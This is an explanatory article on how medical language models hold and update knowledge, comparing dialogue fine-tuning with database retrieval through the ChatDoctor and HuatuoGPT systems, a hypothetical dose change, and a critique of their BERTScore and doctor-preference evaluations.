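# Medical knowledge in language models: training on dialogues compared with retrieval from a database

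## Where a medical language model keeps its knowledge

A medical language model answers health questions from patients and clinicians in ordinary prose. The facts in its answers can come from the model itself, which learns them by training on text such as conversations between doctors and patients, or from a separate collection of documents or records, which the program searches when a question arrives. A system can also use both. For *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about 100,000 patient–doctor conversations and then attached a searchable database of diseases.

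Where a model stores a fact matters because medical advice changes. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) lists several recommendations that were once standard and that medical bodies later withdrew or narrowed, including vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. A model trained before such a change will keep giving the old advice until someone corrects it, and how they correct it depends on where the advice is stored.

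### How the model produces text

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. Most systems pick at random in proportion to such probabilities, so the same question can get different answers, which is a problem for anyone checking a dose. Always picking the most likely token removes this variation but produces generic, repetitive prose.

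The model calculates the probabilities from the input using numbers called weights. ChatDoctor's base model, the general model from which its developers made the medical one, has seven billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards.

Language models seem to store facts in the connections of their feedforward layers, which are large blocks of weights, according to research cited by Jurafsky and Martin. The weights contain no entry for a particular drug that someone could open and read. Jurafsky and Martin add that a model sometimes answers wrongly even when it contains the right fact, apparently because its calculation fails to bring the fact out. Knowledge therefore has to be defined by the model's behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it answers questions about it accurately and consistently,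 and can tell true statements about it from false ones. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) applies a similar test, in which the answer has to hold when the question is reworded.

### Putting knowledge into the weights

Training runs the model over existing text and compares its probabilities with the word that actually came next. For question-and-answer text, the aim is to

minimise over θ: Σ −log p_θ(next word | question, words so far)

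Here θ stands for all the weights, p_θ is the probability that the model assigns with those weights, and the sum runs over every word of every answer in the training set. If the next word is "20" and the model gives it a probability of 0.05, that word adds about 3.0 to the total. At a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.1. The training program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the total. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true or when it was written, so learning to predict an obsolete dose lowers the total just as well as learning to predict a current one, if the obsolete dose is what the training text contains.

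Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller set of examples, such as medical dialogues. Continued pretraining applies the same formula to a large body of plain text, such as medical papers, with no question in front. (Jurafsky and Martin treat continued pretraining as one kind of fine-tuning.) The form of the training text can matter a good deal. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to teach events from 2024 to models trained before that year. On four-option questions, where guessing gets 25%, continued pretraining raised the score of the model Mistral-7B from 27.6% to 32.0%, while fine-tuning on practice questions raised it to 81.3%. However, the practice and test questions came from the same event descriptions, and the fine-tuned model only had to pick an option, so its score is weak evidence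 of how well it would write the facts out unprompted.

Distillation is training on text that another model wrote, usually a stronger one. The training formula stays the same. The text is cheap to produce, but the new model learns the other model's mistakes along with its knowledge, and a given sentence may have no source document. Li and colleagues collected real conversations because they expected machine-written ones to be over-specific and too similar to each other.

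### Looking knowledge up

Retrieval leaves θ alone. The program searches a collection for passages that bear on the question, puts them in front of the model together with the question, and draws the answer from

p_θ(answer | question, retrieved text)

With retrieval, the model still generates text using the same weights, which hold the same knowledge as before. But its next-word probabilities now also depend on the retrieved passage. If the passage gives a maximum of 20 mg, "20" should become a likely next word, even if the model's training text never contained that maximum.

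The older search method uses keywords. The program keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, and scores each document on the words it shares with the question. A word counts for more if it occurs often in the document, and for much more if few other documents contain it. A common measure of rarity is log₁₀(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 drug records, a word that occurs in all of them scores 0 and a drug name that occurs in four scores about 3.4, so the drug name determines the ranking. BM25, a widely used version of keyword search, also adjusts for document length. Because the words have to match, a search for "water tablets" will miss a record that has "diuretic" instead.

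Search by embedding tries to match texts by meaning even when their wording differs, so that a question about "water tablets" can find a passage about a "diuretic". A second, smaller model turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The program computes the vectors for the whole collection in advance. When a question arrives, it computes the question's vector and ranks the passages by dot product, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. With made-up lists of two numbers, a question at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 against one at (1, 0), so the first passage ranks higher. However, passages that differ in one small but decisive detail may have almost identical vectors.

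### Currency, traceability and correction

Anyone responsible for a medical language model will want currency, traceability and correction. Currency is how closely the model's answers follow the latest medical evidence. Traceability means that a reviewer who doubts a statement can find its source. Correction means changing or removing a wrong item so that the affected answers change and nothing else does. Leaving everything else unchanged is the hard part, and a fix that repairs one dose but disturbs five others does not count as a correction here.

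An audit of a clinical model first has to establish which version of the weights and which state of the collection it searches produced a given answer, what instructions came before the question, and whether the program picked its words at random. Without these details, nobody can reproduce the answer, let alone explain it. The audit then has to look for the answer's source. For knowledge in the weights, the closest an auditor can usually get is a description of the training text, and Jurafsky and Martin call for datasheets or model cards with full, replicable information about that text. A retrieval system lets the auditor examine each stage separately. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) did this on a large scale, checking what the search found, which evidence the model selected and what it then wrote. Its material included 2,019 dermatology consultation records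 from the Yale New Haven Health System.

Besides the source, the auditor needs the dates between which it applied, because a faithful copy of a withdrawn guideline is still wrong. After any repair, the auditor also needs tests that cover both the repaired item and closely related ones.

### An invented example: a dose falls from 40 mg to 20 mg

In a hypothetical case, a regulator reviews new safety data on a fictional heart drug, meltrapine, and cuts the maximum daily dose from 40 mg to 20 mg. Before the change, a hospital's language model correctly gave the maximum as 40 mg.

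Suppose first that the dose is stored in the model's weights. The developer can find and delete the old figure in the training dialogues, but this does not change a model already trained on them. The old figure, "40 mg", probably also appeared in the base model's training data, in web pages and papers that the developer never had. The developer therefore has to train the model on new examples so that the new figure outweighs the old one.

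Training a model on a single sentence is not enough to teach it a new fact. When Ovadia and colleagues trained models on articles about recent events, accuracy rose with every extra paraphrase of the same text. Without paraphrases, one of their models, Llama2-7B, got worse, falling from 35% to 22% on four-option questions; with ten paraphrases of each passage it reached 39%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, wrote 150 question–answer pairs for each fact they changed, and added 500 unrelated pairs to protect the model's other knowledge. A model can also learn a new fact only in the wording of its training examples. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found that fine-tuning taught them the trained phrasing of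 a changed fact but carried over poorly to other phrasings. The hospital's model might then answer "20 mg" when a doctor asks for the maximum dose of meltrapine, and still approve a prescription for two 20 mg tablets a day.

Training a model on new knowledge can damage its other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned a small model, SmolLM3-3B, on questions drawn from biomedical articles of mid-2026. Its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 points, but its score for following instructions fell from 71% to 9%. Much of this drop occurred because the model had learned the brevity of its training answers as well as their content. Shi and colleagues largely fixed this by mixing in replies the original model had given to general instructions, a kind of distillation from that model. Averaged over several models and subjects, the loss on general tests shrank from 28.1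 points to 2.4.

Training can also make a model lose facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on facts that the model already had, and that were not in the training set, dropped by about 15 points as it learned new ones. It held steady when the experimenters left the new facts out. Zhang and colleagues changed a single fact and tested the facts connected to it. Of the connected facts that their models had right beforehand, about 35% came out wrong afterwards, and 63.5% did where the two names were almost identical. Such pairs made up less than 1% of their data, but drug names are often confusingly alike. Their changes were deliberately false (moving the capital of France to Lyon, for example) and none concerned medicine, so the rates may not carry over to a real dose change, but they are reason enough to test the drugs whose names resemble meltrapine's.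 Model editing, which changes one fact in a trained model without full retraining, aims to disturb the model less.

After training a model, a careful developer gives the reviewer a dated file of the training examples, the old and new weights, and the test results from before and after, but these records can't be used to trace a particular answer to its source. If the model later writes "20 mg", the reviewer can show that the training file contained "20 mg" but not that the answer came from it. Restoring the old weights undoes the change, but it also removes everything else the model learned in the same run.

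Now suppose the dose is stored in a medicine database, where each drug's record has fields such as usage and contraindications. An editor opens the record for meltrapine and changes the maximum dose from 40 to 20. The software then has to refresh its search index, or it may keep giving the model the old passage. The editor also has to look for other copies of the old maximum, which is probably still in last year's treatment guideline and in a leaflet that someone uploaded and forgot.

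If one of those copies survives, the search may well return it. The old and new texts can be identical except for the number, and the doctor's question contains neither number, so a keyword search can't tell them apart. Embeddings may not help much either. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the figure. The models ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The test used synthetic financial text, but the difference between 40 mg and 20 mg is of the same kind. The system has to store the date of each record and use it to tell the two apart. *VersionRAG* (2025) tests for this with questions about what the version of a law from a particular day contained.

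Developers of a retrieval system also have to choose how many passages to fetch, and Ovadia and colleagues found no number that worked best across their tests. A short list can miss a new record, while a longer one is more likely to include an old leaflet.

Last, the model has to write the answer. Its weights still favour 40 mg, so the new record creates a knowledge conflict, meaning that the retrieved text contradicts the information in the weights. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied an up-to-date document, models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials, but they often followed outdated documents too. Even without an instruction to trust it, a single outdated document overturned 30% of one model's correct answers and 37% of another's. Putting a date on the evidence helped only a little. When the text stated when the evidence had stopped applying, one large model switched to the current answer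 in all 50 test cases. This suggests that if the old meltrapine record is still needed, it should be kept with its end date written into the text. If the search finds nothing, a system with no rule for that case will answer 40 mg from its weights, in equally confident wording.

The reviewer of this system can have an edit history of who changed each record, when, and on whose authority. If the operator keeps logs, the reviewer can also see which passages the model received with each question. A doctor who sees a record's number beside an answer can open that record immediately. The reviewer still has to read both the passages and the answer to check whether the answer follows from them.

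## How ChatDoctor combined dialogue training with a disease database

ChatDoctor combined training on dialogues with retrieval from a database, which the meltrapine example treats separately. Li and colleagues released it in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and revised their paper until June. The dialogues were meant to teach the model how patients describe their complaints and what doctors advise, and the database was meant to make its answers more accurate. The developers restricted the system to academic research, partly because they could not guarantee correct diagnoses. Much stronger models have long since overtaken ChatDoctor, but it is still a useful first case because it is small and its training text is public.

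### Training on 100,000 conversations

The base model was LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in February 2023. Meta had trained it to continue text, so it did not reliably answer questions. Li and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on 52,000 general instructions with answers, which a Stanford group had assembled for a model called Alpaca. An OpenAI model had written the answers, so this step was distillation, but it mostly taught LLaMA to hold a conversation.

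The medical step used HealthCareMagic-100k, a dataset of about 100,000 conversations from the website HealthCareMagic, where patients ask doctors questions. Training made three passes ("epochs") through the dataset and adjusted the weights after every 192 conversations, or roughly 1,560 times in total. It took three hours on six A100 chips, a common data-centre processor of the time.

Three passes through the training data give the model little exposure to a rare fact. If only one doctor in the collection mentioned a certain side effect, the model was trained on that sentence three times in identical wording, without the paraphrases that helped in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. Habits that thousands of doctors share are much easier to learn. ChatDoctor's sample replies greet the patient, acknowledge the question and then move to a likely cause and a next step, much like a doctor's replies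 on such a website.

ChatDoctor's answers were also more definite than ChatGPT's. Asked about a persistent cough, both systems suggested causes, but only ChatDoctor suggested a chest X-ray. When a patient described a lump near the anus, ChatDoctor suggested haemorrhoids and mentioned surgery as a possibility, while ChatGPT offered no diagnosis. Doctors on a consultation website are there to give an opinion, so a model trained on their dialogues learns to name a disease readily. A patient may well prefer ChatDoctor's reply, but nobody examined this patient to find out what the lump was.

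Before training, Li and colleagues automatically removed very short conversations, most of which contained nothing of practical use, and manually removed replies with errors. A manual check can't catch advice that medical bodies withdraw after the check.

They also erased anything that identified a patient or doctor, and corrected the grammar with a program called LanguageTool. Erasing identities protects patients, since models can memorise and repeat their training text, but it also removes most of what an auditor would look for. The public copy described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "ChatDoctor-HealthCareMagic-100k"* has 112,165 rows, each with an instruction, an input (the patient's message) and an output (the doctor's reply). It has no field for a web address, a date or a doctor's specialty. The card's section for describing the data contains only a placeholder request for more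 information.

Someone who finds a doubtful recommendation in this file can therefore read the whole reply, but can't tell whether a cardiologist or a general practitioner wrote it, or how old it was when the model was trained on it. Searching the original website for the sentence may also fail, because the grammar correction may have changed the wording.

### From a patient's question to an answer

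Li and colleagues built the disease database from MedlinePlus, a health information website run by the US National Library of Medicine. One of their sample records, shortened here, covers appendicitis:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Disease | Appendicitis |
| Symptoms | Abdominal pain, often on the right, that starts suddenly and worsens; swelling, poor appetite, nausea, low fever |
| Further tests | CT or ultrasound scan; blood test for infection; urine test to exclude a urinary infection |
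| Treatment | Removal of the appendix; antibiotics, including cefotetan, ceftriaxone and metronidazole |

The record lists antibiotics but gives no doses, so a database of this kind couldn't have settled the question about meltrapine. The record also has no date. The program could also look things up on Wikipedia, which the developers acknowledged might not be fully reliable.

The retrieval uses three prompts, which are instructions that the program gives the model along with other text. The first contains the patient's question and an instruction to list keywords that would help to look up the answer. The program then searches the database or Wikipedia for those keywords. The model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so the program cuts the text it finds into sections of equal length and ranks them by number of keyword hits.

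This ranking is cruder than BM25, which gives rare words more weight. Suppose a parent asks whether the drug Daybue causes diarrhoea, and the model picks out "Daybue" and "diarrhoea" as search terms. If repetitions count as hits, a section about stomach infections that contains "diarrhoea" four times will rank above a section that mentions each term once, although only the second is about the drug.

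The program then gives the model the top five sections, one after another, with a second prompt to select whatever helps answer the question. It uses a third prompt, containing the original question and the selected information, to get the final answer.

The same seven-billion-weight model does all of this work, so the two halves of the system are less separate than they look. If a patient writes that the room spins when they stand up, the search will work much better if the model produces the keyword "vertigo", which it can only get from its weights. The model can also make mistakes in the selection step, such as dropping an exception from a passage about a treatment. By the time the patient sees an answer, the model has rewritten the source twice. To trace a mistake to the step where it occurred, an auditor would need the keywords, the five sections and the selected information as well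 as the final answer.

### A new name and a new drug

Li and colleagues illustrated the benefit of retrieval with questions on recent topics. One was about tests for mpox, the name that the World Health Organization adopted for monkeypox on 28 November 2022. ChatGPT did not recognise the word, but ChatDoctor found information on Wikipedia and described the relevant tests.

The change was mostly in the name. Doctors had known the disease for decades, and ChatGPT might well have answered if asked about "monkeypox". Still, patients use the names they hear in the news, so a system that can't connect a new name with an old disease has a real problem staying up to date.

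The second example is better evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration approved Daybue in March 2023 for Rett syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that affects brain development. Meta had released LLaMA the month before, so the base model can't have learned of the approval, and the HealthCareMagic conversations are very unlikely to have covered it. ChatGPT could not answer correctly, but ChatDoctor did after looking the drug up, so its answer almost certainly came from the retrieved text.

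However, neither example shows that ChatDoctor was the better model. ChatGPT had to answer from its weights, while ChatDoctor could search. Given the same article, ChatGPT would probably have answered too. The developers also chose the examples themselves and do not report how often the search found the wrong text or nothing.

### How close the replies came to a doctor's

For their one numerical test, Li and colleagues collected about 10,000 conversations from a different consultation website, iCliniq. They put the patients' questions to ChatDoctor and ChatGPT and used BERTScore to compare each reply with the doctor's. ChatDoctor averaged 0.8446 and ChatGPT averaged 0.8406.

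Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tested the measure on machine translations and image captions. Earlier measures mostly counted shared words, which can go badly wrong. Given the sentence "people like foreign cars", two common ones rate "people like visiting places abroad" as a closer match than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore compares tokens by meaning instead. A language model such as BERT turns every token into a vector that depends on the words around it, and the program then calculates:

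precision P = the average, over all tokens in the machine's reply, of the similarity to the closest token in the doctor's reply

recall R = the same average taken the other way, over all tokens in the doctor's reply

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision falls when the model's reply contains things that the doctor's doesn't, and recall falls when it leaves out things that the doctor's contains. The F1 score was 0.8446 for ChatDoctor and 0.8406 for ChatGPT. Nearly all of the difference comes from precision, which was 0.8444 for ChatDoctor and 0.8370 for ChatGPT. Recall was almost equal, at 0.8451 and 0.8445. ChatGPT's replies matched the doctors' text about as completely as ChatDoctor's did, but contained more that was unlike it. The extra text may have been padding or sensible warnings that a busy doctor left out.

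The scores look high because BERTScore values cluster near the top of the scale, as Hanna and Bojar (2021) point out in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*. Users can spread the values out by computing (score − a) / (1 − a), where a is an empirical floor. In an example from the documentation of the package *bert-score 0.3.13*, this turns 0.959 into 0.759, which implies a floor of about 0.83 for English text. Li and colleagues do not say which settings they used. If they used the settings in that example, ChatDoctor's rescaled score would be 0.08 and ChatGPT's 0.06, which would mean that neither system came close to reproducing the doctor's reply.

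The difference between the two systems nevertheless has a tiny p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the systems really scored the same on average. Scores for single replies had a standard deviation of about 0.014, more than three times the gap, so a randomly chosen ChatDoctor reply would outscore a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply only about 58% of the time. The p-value is tiny because the test was large, and chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of replies. With 10,000 replies from each system, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0002, and the gap of 0.0040 is 20 times as large. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The p-value doesn't measure whether a gap of 0.004 matters to a patient, since testing more replies of the same quality would have made it even smaller.

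### Why a similar reply can be wrong

If a doctor writes "take 20 mg a day" and a machine writes "take 40 mg a day", only one token differs. Hanna and Bojar tested BERTScore on correct and faulty translations of the same sentences. In one collection, it scored the correct version higher in 75.5% of cases. It did worst on errors in punctuation or small function words, and it was less sensitive to errors in sentences that resembled the reference in vocabulary or style. They also cite earlier findings that BERT handles negation badly and represents numbers imprecisely, both of which are serious weaknesses for checking prescriptions.

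BERTScore can change very little even when the content is reversed, as a medical experiment shows. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) gave models the abstracts of the studies behind published meta-analyses (papers that pool the results of many studies) and asked them to write the conclusions. They then repeated this with the factual claims in the abstracts reversed. A panel of AI judges rated Gemini Flash 2.5's conclusions 3.16 out of 5 with the original abstracts and 1.01 with the reversed ones, but the conclusions' BERTScore fell only from 0.855 to 0.845. The difference in BERTScore between ChatDoctor and ChatGPT is 0.004, smaller than this drop of 0.010.

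BERTScore is somewhat informative about accuracy. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three specialist physicians rated the accuracy of answers about rare lymphatic diseases. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with BERTScore, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4 when it judged the answers using a reference answer. The model that the physicians rated lowest did fairly well on several of the similarity measures. By contrast, *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a pilot study, found that BERTScore followed expert opinion more closely than AI judges did. Those experts also scored qualities such as completeness and structure, so the result is weaker evidence about factual accuracy.

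Some of ChatDoctor's lead could also come from style, such as the greetings and length of its replies. It was trained on replies from one consultation website and tested on replies from another, and the doctors on both write short personal messages to patients. ChatGPT had no such training. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* withdraws an earlier conclusion about its machine-written reports over the same doubt, because their high BERTScore was more plausibly due to shared templates and no comparison had been run without the supporting findings.

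The doctor's reply is also a doubtful standard. It is one doctor's opinion, given online without an examination, and another doctor might give different advice that is just as good. If the iCliniq doctor recommended a treatment that doctors later stopped favouring, a model that also recommends it scores better than one that gives the current advice.

ChatDoctor also lacks a comparison run. In an April 2023 abstract, Li and colleagues credit dialogue training with significant improvements in understanding patients and giving informed advice, and retrieval with significantly better accuracy. But they report no score for the model before dialogue training, and no scores for the same questions with and without retrieval. Their results therefore don't show how much dialogue training or retrieval contributed, or whether the conversations taught the model any medicine that LLaMA lacked. Ha and colleagues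 ran a suitable test, comparing a general model and its medically trained version both with and without the evidence. The medical version's lead was smaller when both had the evidence.

### Changing the advice and showing its source

ChatDoctor's training dialogues contain no medical knowledge newer than the latest conversation, and doctors on a consultation website only write about a new drug once patients ask about it. The dialogues are also undated, so a developer could not sort them to favour recent replies over old ones.

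If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the developer can correct the dialogue-trained half by searching the training file for the drug's name, deleting or rewriting the replies that recommend it, and repeating the medical fine-tuning from the Alpaca stage, which takes three hours. For a model this small, that is easier than trying to train the bad advice away afterwards. As with meltrapine, though, the base model keeps whatever it learned about the drug earlier, and the developer has to retest answers on other subjects.

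The database component needs no training, which Li and colleagues give as one of its advantages. However, the MedlinePlus records are an offline copy, so someone has to copy over any improvement made on the website before ChatDoctor can use it. Wikipedia articles can change within minutes of an announcement, but a mistaken edit can reach patients just as fast.

An editor can correct one record without changing the others, but because the records are organised by disease, a change to the guidance on one drug may require editing many of them. Metronidazole, for example, appears in the appendicitis record and also treats many other infections. If regulators restricted it, the editor would have to find every record that lists it. Even then, the retrieval procedure would not prevent the model from recommending the drug based on what it learned in training.

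The database is also the only part of ChatDoctor that could show patients where a statement came from, but ChatDoctor did not use it for that. The final prompt asks for an answer but not for references, and the published examples are plain prose without links. An operator who had logged the retrieved sections could trace an answer to a MedlinePlus record or a Wikipedia article, but a patient could not. Patients especially need these sources. *Enabling doctor-centric medical AI with LLMs through workflow-aligned tasks and benchmarks* argues that models trained on such dialogues are not accurate enough to advise patients directly, because people without medical training may not notice a mistake. In its example, a patient with abdominal pain and fever, suspected to be appendicitis, loses time because of an incomplete recommendation. ChatDoctor's record for appendicitis lists the scans and blood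 tests that such a patient may need, so a link to it beside the answer would have let the patient see what was missing.

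## How HuatuoGPT learned from doctors and from ChatGPT

HuatuoGPT's developers trained it on replies from Chinese doctors and text written by ChatGPT. All its medical knowledge is in its weights, and unlike ChatDoctor, it has no database to search. *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from May, describes a model with seven billion weights. The revised version, *HuatuoGPT, Towards Taming Language Models To Be a Doctor*, was published that December at the language-processing conference EMNLP, and its main system is a model with 13 billion weights.

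Both versions warn that such models are not ready for real medical use. Public hospitals and community clinics in Shenzhen's Longgang district have since started using systems built on HuatuoGPT to direct patients to the right department and question them before the appointment, according to *HuatuoGPT Medical AI Ecosystem*, a page by FreedomIntelligence, the research group behind the model.

### Why the developers wanted both sources

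Zhang and colleagues give the example of a patient who writes only "I have a stomachache". ChatGPT lists possible causes, explains that a language model cannot diagnose, and suggests rest, a warm compress and over-the-counter medicine. A doctor asks where the pain is, how long it has lasted, whether the patient has vomited and what they ate the night before, and then names acute gastroenteritis as the likely cause.

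HuatuoGPT's developers concluded that doctors and ChatGPT have complementary strengths. Doctors diagnose, prescribe and ask questions, but they are short of time, so their replies are brief and sometimes incoherent. ChatGPT gives patient, detailed and well-organised replies, but it avoids giving a diagnosis and rarely asks for more information. In a preliminary study, a model trained only on doctors' text wrote short, poorly presented replies and did not follow varied instructions well.

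The HuatuoGPT paper's case is weaker on accuracy. It rates doctors' accuracy as high and ChatGPT's as low, but supports this with a single ChatGPT mistake and doesn't count the errors in either source. Its stomach-ache example is also inconsistent in the preprint, where the patient mentions eating crayfish but the doctor blames snail noodles. In the EMNLP version, the doctor blames crayfish.

### Four data sets, all touched by ChatGPT

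| Data set | Size | How the developers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled instructions | 61,400 | They wrote sample requests for different medical roles. ChatGPT wrote more requests like them, then answered as an experienced, friendly clinician |
| Real instructions | 69,768 | They took single questions and doctors' replies from the web. A language model rewrote the replies |
| Distilled conversations | 68,888 | One copy of ChatGPT played a patient, using a real case description. Another played the doctor and saw only the real doctor's diagnosis |
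| Real conversations | 25,986 | They took longer exchanges between patients and doctors. A language model rewrote them |

Together these make 226,042 examples, 42% of them from doctors. Zhang and colleagues also added general Chinese instructions and chats.

According to the EMNLP version, the single replies came from Huatuo-26M and the longer exchanges from MedDialog. *Huatuo-26M, a Large-scale Chinese Medical QA Dataset* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes copying 31.7 million question–answer pairs from one consultation website. Removing repeats and pairs with special characters left 25.3 million, but this kind of cleaning doesn't filter out bad advice.

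The "real" text is less purely the doctors' own because a language model rewrote it. For single replies, the model received the question and the doctor's reply, and had to write a gentler, more detailed and more helpful answer. The prompt included an instruction to refer to the doctor's reply but none to preserve its facts. For conversations, the prompt required more information and an unchanged diagnosis, but did not rule out changes to drugs or doses. If a doctor wrote one line about an ointment and the new version has five, the other four probably came from the rewriting model's weights. The EMNLP version identifies that model as ChatGPT, so ChatGPT contributed to all four data sets.

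### Training on scored answers

After fine-tuning, the developers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

ChatGPT received a patient's question, two of HuatuoGPT's answers and the doctor's reply, which the prompt called the "standard answer". It rated each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, conciseness and similarity to the doctor's reply. For the EMNLP version, ChatGPT rated every pair twice, once in each order, and the developers kept only consistent results. They used the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that starts from HuatuoGPT's fine-tuned weights and can score an answer without seeing a doctor's reply.

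Reinforcement learning then tries to increase

r = r_RM − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r_RM is the reward model's score, π is the model during training and π₀ is the same model before reinforcement learning. The first term encourages answers that the reward model rates highly. The KL term measures how far π has moved away from π₀, and subtracting it discourages the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty and is 0.05 in the preprint, but starts at 0.1 in the EMNLP version.

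The training program estimates KL from the answers it samples. If an answer is now 100 times as likely as it was under π₀, the estimate for that answer is ln 100, or about 4.6. The penalty is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, so a score of 2.00 becomes a reward of 1.77.

Neither term checks an answer against medical evidence. The first depends on the doctors' replies and ChatGPT's assessment of what resembles them, and the second favours whatever the model wrote before, right or wrong. This stage changed only the model's last two layers, so most of the weights stayed as they were after fine-tuning.

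### What the doctors' ratings show

In the preprint, doctors compared answers to 100 single questions, mostly knowing little more than what a patient had typed into a search engine. They preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT in 52% of comparisons, but to GPT-4 in only 10.5%. For longer conversations, ChatGPT simulated the patient in 50 real cases, and the doctors preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT in 58%.

Neither result against ChatGPT is good evidence of a difference. We would expect a split like 52 to 48 from two equally good systems. With 50 cases, such systems would produce a split at least as uneven as 58 to 42 about a third of the time. The loss to GPT-4 is far too large to be due to chance.

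The larger model in the EMNLP version did somewhat better. Against ChatGPT, it won 35 single questions, tied 32 and lost 33, and it won 27 conversations, tied 8 and lost 15. Against GPT-4, it won 22 questions, tied 24 and lost 54. But the three doctors can't have spent long on each comparison. They earned 200 yuan an hour and 800 yuan in total, which pays for four hours of work, or twelve if each doctor received 800 yuan. Unless they also worked unpaid, even twelve hours would allow less than a minute for each of the 800 comparisons in the results, which is enough time to notice a helpful question or a missing diagnosis but hardly enough to check a dose.

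Zhang and colleagues also trained versions on only one kind of text. The preprint just prints sample replies, in which the version trained on doctors' text asks questions and the version trained on ChatGPT's text gives longer, tidier advice. The EMNLP version has numbers, with GPT-4 as the judge. They show how often each version beat ChatGPT, counting a tie as half a win:

| Version | Single questions | Conversations |
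|---|---|---|
| Full HuatuoGPT | 57.5% | 66% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Distilled text only | 47% | 43% |
| Real text only | 38.5% | 64% |

For single questions, combining the two sources helped, and reinforcement learning added another seven points. In conversations, the doctors' text alone did almost as well as the full system. However, the test favoured the doctors' text, because the judging prompt specified a human doctor's tone, manner and vocabulary, and the patient cases came from MedDialog, the same source as the real training conversations. These numbers are evidence about how the model conducts a consultation, but they don't show whether it learned more correct medicine from the doctors or from ChatGPT. The comparison could hardly have shown that anyway, because ChatGPT had rewritten the doctors' text.

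### Tracing a claim about metformin

In the table that describes their data, Zhang and colleagues include a doctor's reply to a patient with diabetes and a blood pressure of 160/90 who asks which blood-pressure drug to take. The doctor recommends enalapril, which lowers blood pressure, and metformin, a diabetes drug. The doctor then cites "recent research" for further benefits of metformin, including preventing cancer and prolonging life, but names no study and doesn't say which patients would benefit.

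Fine-tuning goes over this reply three times, each time making the model slightly more likely to produce both the sound part (metformin for diabetes) and the doubtful part (metformin against cancer). Suppose HuatuoGPT later tells a patient that metformin prevents cancer, and a reviewer wants to know why.

The reviewer can start with the training set, 226,000 rows that the group has published as FreedomIntelligence's *HuatuoGPT-sft-data-v1*. A search for "metformin" and "cancer" should find this reply if the rewriting kept the claim, but will miss any that use a brand name or the word "tumour". As with meltrapine, the claim may instead have come from the base model. To find out, the reviewer would have to ask the base model the question, or retrain HuatuoGPT without the matching rows and see whether the claim disappears.

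The claim is harder to date. The doctors' names, hospitals and departments were recorded for Huatuo-26M, but the dataset's description mentions no dates. The reply must be older than the preprint of May 2023, and its "recent research" could be many years older. The rewriting prompt for single replies called only for a new answer, so the patient's question should have kept its original wording. The reviewer could search for that question on the consultation website and might find a dated page.

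To remove the claim, developers would edit the matching rows and repeat the fine-tuning, as with ChatDoctor. They may also need to replace the reward model. If the metformin reply served as a "standard answer", an answer without the cancer claim was less similar to it and could have lost points. FreedomIntelligence has published its *HuatuoGPT reward model 7B*, so a reviewer can test this by comparing its scores for two answers that differ only in the claim.

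Reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to remove the cancer claim. If the fine-tuned model includes it in 90% of its answers about metformin, a model that never included it would incur a KL penalty of at least 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12. The reward model would have to score the corrected answers higher by enough to offset that penalty. Model editing is another option. After any repair, the reviewer has to check that the cancer claim is gone and that the diabetes advice remains.

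### When ChatGPT is the source of the error

Zhang and colleagues cite a mistake ChatGPT made about a Chinese phrase on "three, four, five", the sides of a right-angled triangle. ChatGPT explained the phrase as a way of tuning the guqin, a traditional stringed instrument. A similar medical mistake in the distilled data could not be traced to a website, doctor or study. A reviewer could at best recover the prompt and the version of ChatGPT that answered it. Asking ChatGPT again would prove little, since OpenAI has replaced the model many times.

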